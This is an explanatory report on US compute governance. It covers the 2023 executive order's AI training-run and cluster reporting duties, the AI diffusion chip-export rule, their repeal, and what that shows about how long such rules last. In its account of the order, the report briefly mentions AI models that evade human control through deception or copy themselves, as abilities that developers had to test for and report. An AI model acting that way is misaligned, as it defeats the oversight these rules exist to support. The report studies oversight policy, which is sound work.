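# The Repeal of US Compute Reporting and AI Chip Export Rules, and What It Shows About the Durability of Compute Governance

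## The two rules and the idea of compute governance as insurance

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, together with the chips and data centres that supply it. Compute governance means monitoring or steering AI development through compute. A government can decide who may buy the chips, or require companies to disclose what compute they own and how they use it. The United States tried both. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required AI developers to report very large training runs and computing clusters. In January 2025, in the last days of his term, his administration issued the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", usually called the AI diffusion rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced AI chips.

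President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the diffusion rule, the government dropped it in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Despite that title, the rule stayed in the law books until November 2026, when the Commerce Department repealed it through a regulation called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (the remote access rule), which also brought in new chip controls.

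How much these reversals matter depends on what compute rules are for. If they are meant to be ready in case AI turns out to be hard to control, how long they last matters a great deal.

### Why compute is a handle for governance

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues explain why compute is easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone can copy them easily once they are published. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make them governable.

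Large amounts of compute are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking, and a building that uses that much electricity is hard to hide. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip that one customer is using is unavailable to everyone else. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply is also concentrated in very few firms. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips and depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, while Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. A government with leverage over a few companies can therefore influence most of the world's supply.

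This approach works only if compute has a lot to do with what AI systems can do. Sastry and colleagues point out that the compute behind notable AI models doubled roughly every six months after 2010, and that developers kept paying for it because more compute reliably produced more capable models. They also acknowledge that compute is only a rough proxy for danger. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated, and a small specialised model could be dangerous while staying far below any threshold. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what the machines inside are computing, which is a large part of the argument for making companies report.

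The same paper sorts the uses of compute governance into visibility (knowing who is building what), allocation (influencing who gets to build) and enforcement (ensuring compliance with rules). The 2023 reporting rules were almost entirely about visibility. The diffusion rule was mostly about allocation, since it would have influenced which countries could acquire large stocks of chips.

### FLOP, FLOP/s and TPP

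The rules use three units that are easy to confuse. Two of them are FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which counts the total arithmetic steps in a training run, and FLOP/s, which measures how many of those steps a machine performs each second.

Executive Order 14110 used both kinds of measure, covering training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at the second threshold, running at its theoretical top speed, would finish a training run at the first in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or a little under twelve days. Real training takes longer because chips can't sustain their theoretical top speed.

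Export controls apply to chips, so they need a measure of each chip's performance. The US regulations use total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of binary digits (bits) in each number it processes. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so without this multiplication a manufacturer could make the same chip look faster or slower by choosing a different precision. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800 (990 × 16). On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, so the TPP is the same.

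Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of a group of chips. The remote access rule requires a licence when chips are going to a data centre that gives certain foreign companies, mainly Chinese ones, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. At 15,800 TPP each, about 760 H100s reach that limit. TechCrunch puts the number at about 750, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is a small cluster by the standards of the 2023 order. Running at top speed on 16-bit numbers, 750 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, and a company would need over a hundred times as many chips to reach the order's cluster threshold. The 2026 threshold limits how much computing power a Chinese company can rent for almost any purpose, whereas the 2023 thresholds picked out the largest frontier projects.

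### Who makes the rules, and in what legal form

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls. It writes the Export Administration Regulations, decides whether to grant the licences that exporters need before shipping controlled items, and pursues companies that break the rules. BIS would also have collected the reports under the 2023 order, so both measures depended on the same bureau.

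Four legal forms come up in this history, and they differ in how much work it takes to get rid of them.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can use existing legal powers but can't create new ones, and the next president can cancel it by signing another order.

A proposed rule is a draft regulation that an agency publishes for comment. A final rule is more durable than an executive order, but a draft binds nobody until the agency issues a final version, and an agency that loses interest can leave it unfinished.

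An interim final rule takes effect on the date the agency sets, usually on or soon after publication, and the agency takes comments afterwards. BIS has repeatedly used this form for chip controls. It issued its first big set of controls on AI chips for China this way in October 2022, and updated them the same way a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The diffusion rule and its replacement are also interim final rules. The replacement took effect on the day it was published, 19 November 2026, with comments open until 19 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Removing such a rule takes another regulation, but a new administration can write that regulation in the same quick form and tell its officials to stop enforcing the old rule in the meantime.

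A statute is an act of Congress, and only Congress can repeal it. An agency may do only what statutes allow. BIS gets its authority over exports from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and it is uncertain how far that authority extends. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), notes that BIS used to tell companies that the export regulations did not cover selling computing capacity as a service. BIS also lobbied for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed one. It then issued the remote access rule under the 2018 act.

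A measure's legal form doesn't determine how long it lasts. The 2022 controls on China had the same form as the diffusion rule, but they stayed in force after the change of president. When BIS abandoned the diffusion rule in May 2025, it announced no plans to change the 2022 controls, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

### The insurance idea

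Nobody knows how hard it will be to keep advanced AI systems under human control. If it proves hard, a government will want to find out quickly who is training what, and it may want to slow some of it down. It will need reporting systems that companies already know how to use, licensing offices with manageable backlogs, and staff who understand chips, all of which take time to build. The insurance argument is that a government should build this capacity before it knows whether it will need it. If control proves easy, the rules will have cost money and irritated companies for little return, but the argument treats that cost as an insurance premium. The capacity protects the government only if it works when needed.

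The 2023 order fits this description fairly well. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024, no publicly known model had reached the 10^26 threshold, which was meant to catch future models. They also give a reason why insurance adopted late may be of little use. Training a frontier model takes an enormous cluster, but running one copy of the finished model takes only a modest number of chips. Once someone steals the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or the developer releases them, the copies are extremely difficult to trace. Compute therefore gives a government the most leverage before and during training.

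This insurance has nontrivial drawbacks. The Commerce Department said in 2025 that the diffusion rule would have "stifled American innovation", and US chipmakers and many foreign governments also objected to it. Sastry and colleagues warn that if the government collects sensitive compute information through reporting, its files would be an obvious target for spies. Someone who thinks the bad scenario is very unlikely, or that compute rules would do little good in it, can reasonably decline the insurance.

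The comparison with ordinary insurance fails on the point that matters most here, which is whether the cover lasts. A homeowner's contract still binds the insurer after a change of chief executive, but any later government can drop compute rules. An interim final rule can bind on the day it is published, so the legal text can return as soon as a danger appears. It is much less clear that a government could restore trained staff that quickly, or several years of past reports to compare a new one against. Even the text can be slow to return. BIS took eighteen months to replace the diffusion rule, a gap that the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) likens to throwing out the old toaster before buying another. A government would presumably move faster in a real emergency, but the delay gives some idea of the pace when there isn't one.

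### Three senses of durability

"Did the rule last?" can mean three different things, and the answers come apart.

Formal survival means a measure is still law, whether or not anyone applies it. Operation means companies are complying with it or officials are enforcing it. The diffusion rule survived formally without operating. It became law in January 2025, and in May the head of BIS, Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement staff to ignore it until its formal repeal. It was law for twenty-two months, and BIS says in the remote access rule that nobody ever enforced it.

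Return of function means that a later measure serves some of the purposes of a repealed one, under another name or on another legal basis. The remote access rule abolished the diffusion rule's ranking of countries and its controls on model weights. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how it also introduced licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and kept a few of the old rule's provisions. The new rule therefore restored some of the diffusion rule's function, but for fewer countries.

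The reporting side has a weaker parallel. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, and the Congressional Research Service finds in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order. But its oversight of advanced models is voluntary, so a company can choose not to report.

The value of a compute rule as insurance depends on whether it is operating when it is needed. A rule that stays on the books without operating helps to the extent that it can be restarted more quickly. A new measure that restores the rule's function helps if it covers the same danger and arrives in time.

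| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with its reporting duties (30 October). In the same month BIS updates its 2022 chip controls on China. |
| January 2024 | The White House announces that the Commerce Department has begun to compel reports from AI developers. |
| September 2024 | BIS proposes a regulation to put the reporting duties on a regular footing. |
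| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI diffusion rule. President Trump takes office and revokes Executive Order 14110 (20 January). |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule (13 May), two days before the compliance date. |
| June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary oversight of advanced AI models (2 June). |
| November 2026 | The remote access rule takes effect (19 November). It repeals most of the diffusion rule and adds new chip controls. |

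## What the 2023 reporting rules required and what had been built

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing very capable AI models and from anyone who owned a very large computing cluster. The order bound the secretary, not the companies, so its effect depended on what the Commerce Department did next.

### Who had to report, and what

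The order covered "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. BIS later put the definition into its draft regulation, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). The definition's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards against these uses still counted. Nobody can be sure before training whether a model will have these abilities, so in practice the amount of compute determined who had to report.

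The order (Federal Register, 2023) required developers to report their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to disclose who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and any measures they took in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could make biological weapons easier to acquire, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, influence real or virtual events through software tools, or copy itself.

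Section 4.2 didn't oblige anyone to run such tests, so a company that had never tested its model for biological risks had nothing to report about them. Nor did the section require systems to be safe before release. Officials would have learned what a company had found, but they would have needed some other power to act on it. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, made the duty sound stricter when he told Boak, in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024), that the government wanted to know systems were safe before release and that companies had to "meet that bar".

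Cluster owners had to report only that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. This requirement applied to individuals and organisations of every kind, including cloud providers that trained no models of their own.

The legal power came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law of 1950 that lets the president direct private industry for the sake of national defence. An earlier executive order, from 2012, had already delegated the act's information-gathering power to the Commerce Department, which had passed it on to BIS. (Section 4.2 also called for separate rules on the foreign customers of US cloud companies, under a different law.)

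### The thresholds, with a worked example

The order told the secretary to define which models and clusters counted and to keep the definition up to date, and it set defaults for the meantime. A model counted if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster counted if it had a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second, sat in a single data centre, and linked its machines, directly or through one another, at more than 100 gigabits per second. The networking condition matters because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results during a training run. A warehouse of poorly connected computers could have the same total speed but be of little use for training.

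An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 of them:

100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20 operations per second.

By Sastry and colleagues' figures, this cluster would draw more than 125 megawatts before cooling. If the chips average 40% of their top speed in real training, which is a reasonable figure for a well-run project, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches the model threshold in

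10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The same cluster could do that in under six days. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take the cluster about 145 days. The threshold was therefore about five times the compute used for GPT-4, a leading model in the year of the order, and about a fifth of that used for Grok 4, released less than two years after the order. These are outsiders' estimates, which is one reason to have companies report the actual figures.

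The model and cluster thresholds could also apply to different companies. A developer with 50,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in 58 days without owning a reportable cluster. The gap is much wider for biological models, because a thousand H100s, one per cent of a reportable cluster, perform 10^23 operations in about three days at 40% utilisation. The government would have had no warning of such a model from cluster reports, and would have depended entirely on the developer to declare it.

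The order also set its thresholds in "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying their precision. At 8-bit precision, which doubles an H100's speed, about 50,000 chips would reach the cluster threshold. TPP, the measure used in the export rules, avoids this problem.

### The survey of January 2024

BIS issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. Three days later, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that the administration had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from the developers of the most powerful systems, and that those companies now had to report large clusters as well. Boak noted that companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard, because NIST still had to write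 one.

Under the existing survey regulations, nobody had to report anything until BIS sent a survey, as Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* explains. A survey is normally a single set of questions answered once, so BIS had to send another to get new information. On the day the department's survey went out, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the reporting as more continuous than this. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), quote her as saying that it required companies to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and to share the safety data.

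BIS's later statements fit the narrower reading. Its September 2024 press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), refers to a "pilot survey". In the draft regulation, BIS proposed that companies that had completed the survey report any changes since then, which would be odd if it had already been receiving updates. The government therefore probably had one set of data from early 2024 and no regular reports after that.

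BIS wrote in the draft that it had "collected information" through the survey, so companies did answer. The public learned very little about the survey. When Bullock and colleagues wrote in July 2024, the government had published no details of the requirements beyond the order itself and a few remarks by officials.

### The regulation BIS proposed in September 2024

The draft regulation appeared in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024, with comments open until 11 October. It would have replaced occasional surveys with a standing reporting requirement for any US company, organisation or resident that crossed a threshold or planned to cross one within six months.

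Reports were due by e-mail on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. The first message only had to identify the training run or cluster. BIS would then send detailed questions, which had to cover the subjects in the executive order, though BIS could add others. The company had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct incomplete answers, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company with nothing new to report still had to confirm this every quarter until it had done so seven times in a row.

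BIS kept the 10^26 threshold and rewrote the definition of a cluster.

| Condition | Executive order, October 2023 | BIS draft, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, without sparsity |
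| Cluster networking | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data centre | No such condition |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Quarterly, with plans for the next six months |

Sparsity is a chip feature that skips over zeros in a calculation, and manufacturers often advertise speeds that assume it. Leaving it out stops a cluster from crossing the threshold just because of an advertised speed. BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, though it did not specify the precision. The change to the location requirement looks more important. Under the order, a company could have split its chips between two neighbouring buildings and argued that it had two small clusters. The draft appears to prevent this, provided that the link between the buildings is fast enough. But tripling the networking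 speed threshold would have exempted some clusters with slower networks that the order covered.

BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds, all of them large technology firms. It also wrote, citing work by Epoch, that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the model threshold. The range of companies is strangely wide, given that BIS had surveyed them earlier in the year. BIS may have kept it vague to protect confidential answers, or it may not have been able to determine the number from the survey.

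The burden would have been small. BIS estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours for each of 15 companies, which is roughly two months' work for one person. BIS wanted the rule, so its estimate might well have been too low, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the burden to matter to firms of this size.

Under the draft rule, BIS would have heard about a training run up to six months before it began if the company had planned it well ahead. But a company that decided on 16 April to start a 29-day run could have finished in mid-May and would not have had to report it until 15 July. Its answers to the detailed questions might then have arrived in August. The draft gave BIS no power to make a company delay its training. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets officials inspect records and premises, but the draft set up no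 inspections, so BIS would have relied on what companies chose to declare, backed by the threat of penalties.

Anthropic and OpenAI asked for changes to the proposed rule but did not object to compulsory reporting itself. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, summarised their comments in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024). Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of four times, which would have doubled the longest delay before BIS learned of a quickly planned training run. It also asked for more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions, and secure handling of the information it submitted. OpenAI wanted BIS to request only standardised information relevant to national security.

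Some commenters thought the draft was too weak. Chaudhry's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, asked for a chip registry and a confidential channel for employees to report problems. Either would have given BIS a way to check what companies declared.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

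Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as he thinks necessary or appropriate to administer the act. This power expressly covers gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Congress has widened the act's definition of "national defense" several times, and it now includes energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

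BIS wrote its draft to fit this language. It argued that makers of military vehicles, intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know how many companies could supply advanced models, whether those models were reliable and secure, and what an enemy might do with them.

Opposition began before the survey went out. Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) reported that critics saw a textbook case of executive overreach, and quoted Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, as saying "There's not a national emergency" on AI. Bullock and colleagues answer that section 705 doesn't require one. Others argued that the act exists to promote production and can't justify restrictions on it. Bullock and colleagues reply that safety testing is an ordinary part of making a sophisticated product,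 and they point to a 2018 BIS survey of the C-17 military aircraft's supply chain that devoted more than ten pages to manufacturers' security spending.

They concede that this use of the power was unusual. BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of an industry, as it did for AI in 1994, and open-ended reporting was new. President George H. W. Bush had complained in 1992 that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" on business owners.

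The most developed case against the order is Mehra's *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University. Mehra accepts that section 705 is broadly worded, but argues that the power exists only to help administer the rest of the act, which aims to secure supplies of critical goods in foreseeable emergencies. AI was not in short supply, and on this view the information was meant to prepare future regulation, which Congress had never authorised. Mehra adds that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to read a sweeping new power into an old law when the economic or political stakes are high.

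I find the objection about purpose stronger than the one about stakes.

It is hard to describe 5,000 hours of paperwork a year as an economic upheaval. It is fairer to question whether the reports would have served national defence, because several of their subjects, such as a model's ability to copy itself, are only distantly related to military supply. Mehra weakens this point by quoting passages about discrimination and the labelling of AI-generated content as though they explained the reporting duties. Those passages aren't in section 4.2, whose stated aim is the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence. Mehra also accepts that a president could probably require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if the order tied this to threats from foreign adversaries. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the reasons an order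 gives, and a later president could give different ones.

No court had ruled on the question when Bullock wrote in October 2024. He thought a lawsuit was unlikely because it would probably have to come from one of the companies that had just declined to object, and he expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped them. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act much more aggressively, to make Anthropic give up limits on the use of its Claude models, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026).

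### What existed in January 2025

BIS had the answers to one survey, by then a year old. It also had a presidential instruction to collect more, and the legal power to send another survey whenever it wanted.

The quarterly schedule, the new cluster definition and the deadlines for answers existed only in the draft rule. AGORA (2024), a database of AI policy documents, still listed the proposal as not finalised in a summary based on a mid-November copy. President Trump revoked the order before BIS had finalised the rule. Even a final rule would soon have depended on Congress renewing the Defense Production Act, which was due to expire in September 2025.

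BIS already had some of what it needed to collect the reports. It had long run industrial surveys, and it planned to collect the AI reports under the White House budget office's existing approval for those surveys. The act's confidentiality rules would have covered the answers. The draft listed an email address for notifications and a contact in BIS's Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security. But in the same draft, BIS was still asking the public how it should collect and store such sensitive information, and in the press release a senior official, Thea Rozman Kendler, said that the bureau was "developing a system" to identify new capabilities.

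The draft, the press release and the White House announcement contain no figures for how many companies received the survey, how many answered it, or how many officials read the answers. Bullock had hoped that regular reports would teach BIS which questions to ask and what the answers meant. BIS staff had only one survey to learn from, at a time when hardly any model was large enough to meet the reporting threshold.

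## How the reporting rules ended in January 2025

On 20 January, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled 78 of President Biden's orders and memoranda. The AI order was the 59th item on the list. Trump did not need a comment period, a vote in Congress or a finding that the reporting duties had failed to end them.

### The reasons the administration gave

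Trump opened the order by complaining about diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", without mentioning AI. His only immediate instruction to agency heads was to stop promoting diversity, equity and inclusion. He left the rest to the directors of the White House's Domestic Policy Council and National Economic Council, who were to review everything agencies had done under the 78 documents.

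Trump explained his decision on AI three days later in Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". He wrote that American AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and that existing policies were "barriers to American AI innovation". He made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

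The second order also reassigned the review of AI measures to the president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser. They had to identify anything done under Biden's order that might hinder the new policy, and agencies then had to "suspend, revise, or rescind" it. An agency that couldn't do so immediately had to grant every exemption its rules allowed until it could.

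Neither order mentions training runs, computing clusters or the Defense Production Act, so any case against the reporting duties has to rest on the orders' general reasons. The charge of ideological bias has little bearing on these duties, because the passages on discrimination were in other parts of Biden's order. The charge about innovation is more relevant, but BIS's estimate of the burden was small, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had opposed compulsory reports.

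Mehra suspected that the information was meant to prepare for later regulation, and someone who expects licensing to follow reporting has a reason to oppose even reports that are easy to produce. This was a better argument against reporting than the ones Trump gave, but he didn't make it in either order. He also didn't answer the case that supporters of reporting had made in the autumn of 2024.

Trump could have revoked most of Executive Order 14110 and kept section 4.2. The White House's January list of revoked orders left out another Biden order, Executive Order 14141 of 14 January 2025 on building AI infrastructure, though it included one Biden signed two days later. Trump revoked the infrastructure order only in July, when he issued his own order on data centre permits.

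### What became of the duty, the draft and the data

Companies had already answered the January 2024 survey, so probably none had a report outstanding on the day of the revocation. The revocation ended the Secretary of Commerce's obligation to keep asking companies for reports.

BIS kept its power to request information and could legally have sent AI developers a second survey on 21 January. Both of Trump's orders contain a standard clause that preserves "the authority granted by law" to departments and agencies. The 2012 order that delegated the information power to the Commerce Department wasn't on the January list of rescissions, since every item on it dates from 2021 or later.

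BIS has continued to survey other industries. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) would survey about 500 manufacturers on the obstacles to 3D printing for defence.

The draft regulation of September 2024 lost one of its two main legal bases when Trump revoked Biden's order. BIS had issued the draft "principally pursuant to" that order and the Defense Production Act, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. BIS doesn't appear to have published either a final version or a notice of withdrawal, and it could abandon the draft without publishing either.

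A later administration could in theory revive the draft and base it on the act alone. It would probably start over, though, because the comments date from 2024, and so does BIS's estimate that virtually every model in use fell below the threshold.

If BIS had finished the regulation before Biden left office, its text would have outlasted the executive order, because revoking an order doesn't erase a regulation that rests on a statute. But Trump's instruction to grant "all available exemptions" was written for this situation, and BIS could also have declined to pursue companies that failed to report. A final rule would therefore probably have stopped operating within weeks or months. Its remaining value would have been that a later president could start enforcing it again without drafting a new one.

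BIS probably still has the answers from 2024, because Trump didn't order anyone to destroy or return them and federal agencies can't normally discard records at will. Officials could use them as a baseline for measuring later growth, but the answers don't cover the models and clusters that companies built afterwards.

### The Defense Production Act since 2025

A president who wants the reports back can sign a new order in a day. But the order can require companies to report only while the Defense Production Act is in force, and Congress has recently been renewing the Act for months at a time.

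| When Congress acted | Law | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Defence authorisation act for 2019 | 30 September 2025 |
| November 2025, after a lapse | Public Law 119-37 | 30 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | Defence authorisation act for 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | Stopgap funding law, H.R. 6500 | 11 December 2026 |

The first deadline to renew the Defense Production Act passed without a renewal, and most of the government's powers under it expired on 30 September 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* noted that this attracted less attention than the simultaneous lapse of research programmes for small businesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four provisions that never expire, but they do not include Section 705, the power to obtain information from businesses. BIS therefore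 could not have used the act to make an AI company report anything until Congress revived it in November.

Under the draft rule, one of the quarterly reports would have been due on 15 October 2025, during that lapse. So even if Trump had wanted the reports and BIS had finished the rule, the government would have had no power under the act to enforce that deadline.

The latest extension came in a stopgap funding law. The Senate's text of the bill, the Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. President Trump signed the law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the authorities that the signed version extended.

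These short extensions don't seem to reflect opposition to the information power. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950. It describes disputes over clean-energy spending, fossil fuels and housing, and none of the amendments it mentions would repeal section 705. The Trump administration also has its own uses for the act, which figured in the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026 (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*).

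The more mundane danger is that Congress now renews the act for less than a year at a time. It renewed the act for five years in 2014 and for about six the next time, but the three latest renewals moved the expiry date by four months, eight months and ten weeks. Each new deadline ties renewal to whatever else Congress is fighting about at the time.

Congress is fighting over many issues in December 2026, and funding for the whole government runs out on the same day as the act. The annual defence bill, which carried two of the last four renewals, had not reached the Senate floor when Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reviewed the calendar in late October. After the November elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers. Congress has renewed the act so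 often that another short extension looks more likely than a long lapse. But a president who needed compulsory reports during even a brief lapse would have to find another legal basis or ask companies to report voluntarily.

### The cloud proposal, which had a second legal basis

A second set of rules from January 2024 offers a partial test of whether the revocation itself ended the reporting rules. On 29 January 2024, three days after it sent the AI survey, BIS published a draft regulation for US companies that rent out computing power over the internet. The trade-law summary *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* explains that these companies and their foreign resellers would have had to run customer identification programmes, similar to the "know your customer" checks already used in other industries. The aim was to stop foreign attackers from using American cloud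 services against the United States, including by training large AI models on them.

This draft also relied on an order from Trump. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) cites as its mandate Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. That order directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers. Biden's 2023 order added the AI-specific part, under which cloud companies would have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks.

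Executive Order 13984 wasn't on the January 2025 list, and the national emergency behind it continued. President Obama had declared that emergency in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. Biden's AI order had amended the declaration, so Trump had to tell Congress that he had revoked the order. In his letter of 17 March 2025, which accompanies the text of the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he wrote that the emergency "remains in effect".

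The identity checks therefore kept a second legal basis, which Trump himself had created, so BIS still had the authority to require them. But AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), which is based on a March 2025 copy of the draft, lists the rule as "not yet enacted", and BIS doesn't appear to have finalised or withdrawn it since.

The comparison is imperfect because the proposal was moving slowly long before Trump returned. BIS took three years to draft the rule after the 2021 order. Comments closed in April 2024, and the Biden administration left office almost nine months later without issuing a final version. Industry had also raised objections that would have taken time to resolve. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued that the draft's definition of a cloud service had no coherent scope, that it gave too little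 guidance on what would count as an adequate identification programme, and that it misjudged how much providers know about their customers. The group wanted the department to promote industry's own programmes against abuse before imposing rules.

Still, the case weakens the explanation that BIS ended AI reporting because it had lost its legal authority. BIS had authority for identity checks on cloud customers, under an order from the sitting president, and left them unfinished. When it acted on foreign access to cloud computing in November 2026, it relied on export control law. An additional legal basis helps a measure continue mainly when the administration already wants to continue it.

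### How much the revocation destroyed

The government lost a pilot (the one survey) and a plan (the draft regulation). It had never had a working system of regular reports.

By this measure the immediate damage was small, and a determined administration could repeat the pilot quickly. BIS sent the first survey 88 days after Biden signed his order, and it could now start from the earlier questions. A standing regulation would take longer. BIS took more than ten months to publish its 2024 draft, and Biden's term ended four months later, before the rule was final.

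The larger loss is the records BIS never collected. If BIS had finished the regulation by April 2025 and a willing president had kept it in force, seven quarterly deadlines would have passed by November 2026. Even without the one that fell during the lapse of the Defense Production Act, officials would have had six rounds of reports. Those reports would have covered the period when, by Epoch's estimates, the largest training runs first went well past 10^26 operations. Companies could reconstruct some of that history for a new survey, such as the size of past runs and when clusters opened. But the survey couldn't recover what companies were planning at the time, or give BIS staff practice in checking those plans against what followed.

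## What the AI diffusion rule would have done and why it was withdrawn

The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a week before leaving office. BIS made it effective on 13 January 2025 and published it two days later, but gave companies until 15 May to comply. Earlier controls covered chip sales to China and a limited number of other countries. From May, the new rule would have extended US licensing to every foreign sale of advanced data-centre chips.

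### Who could buy chips

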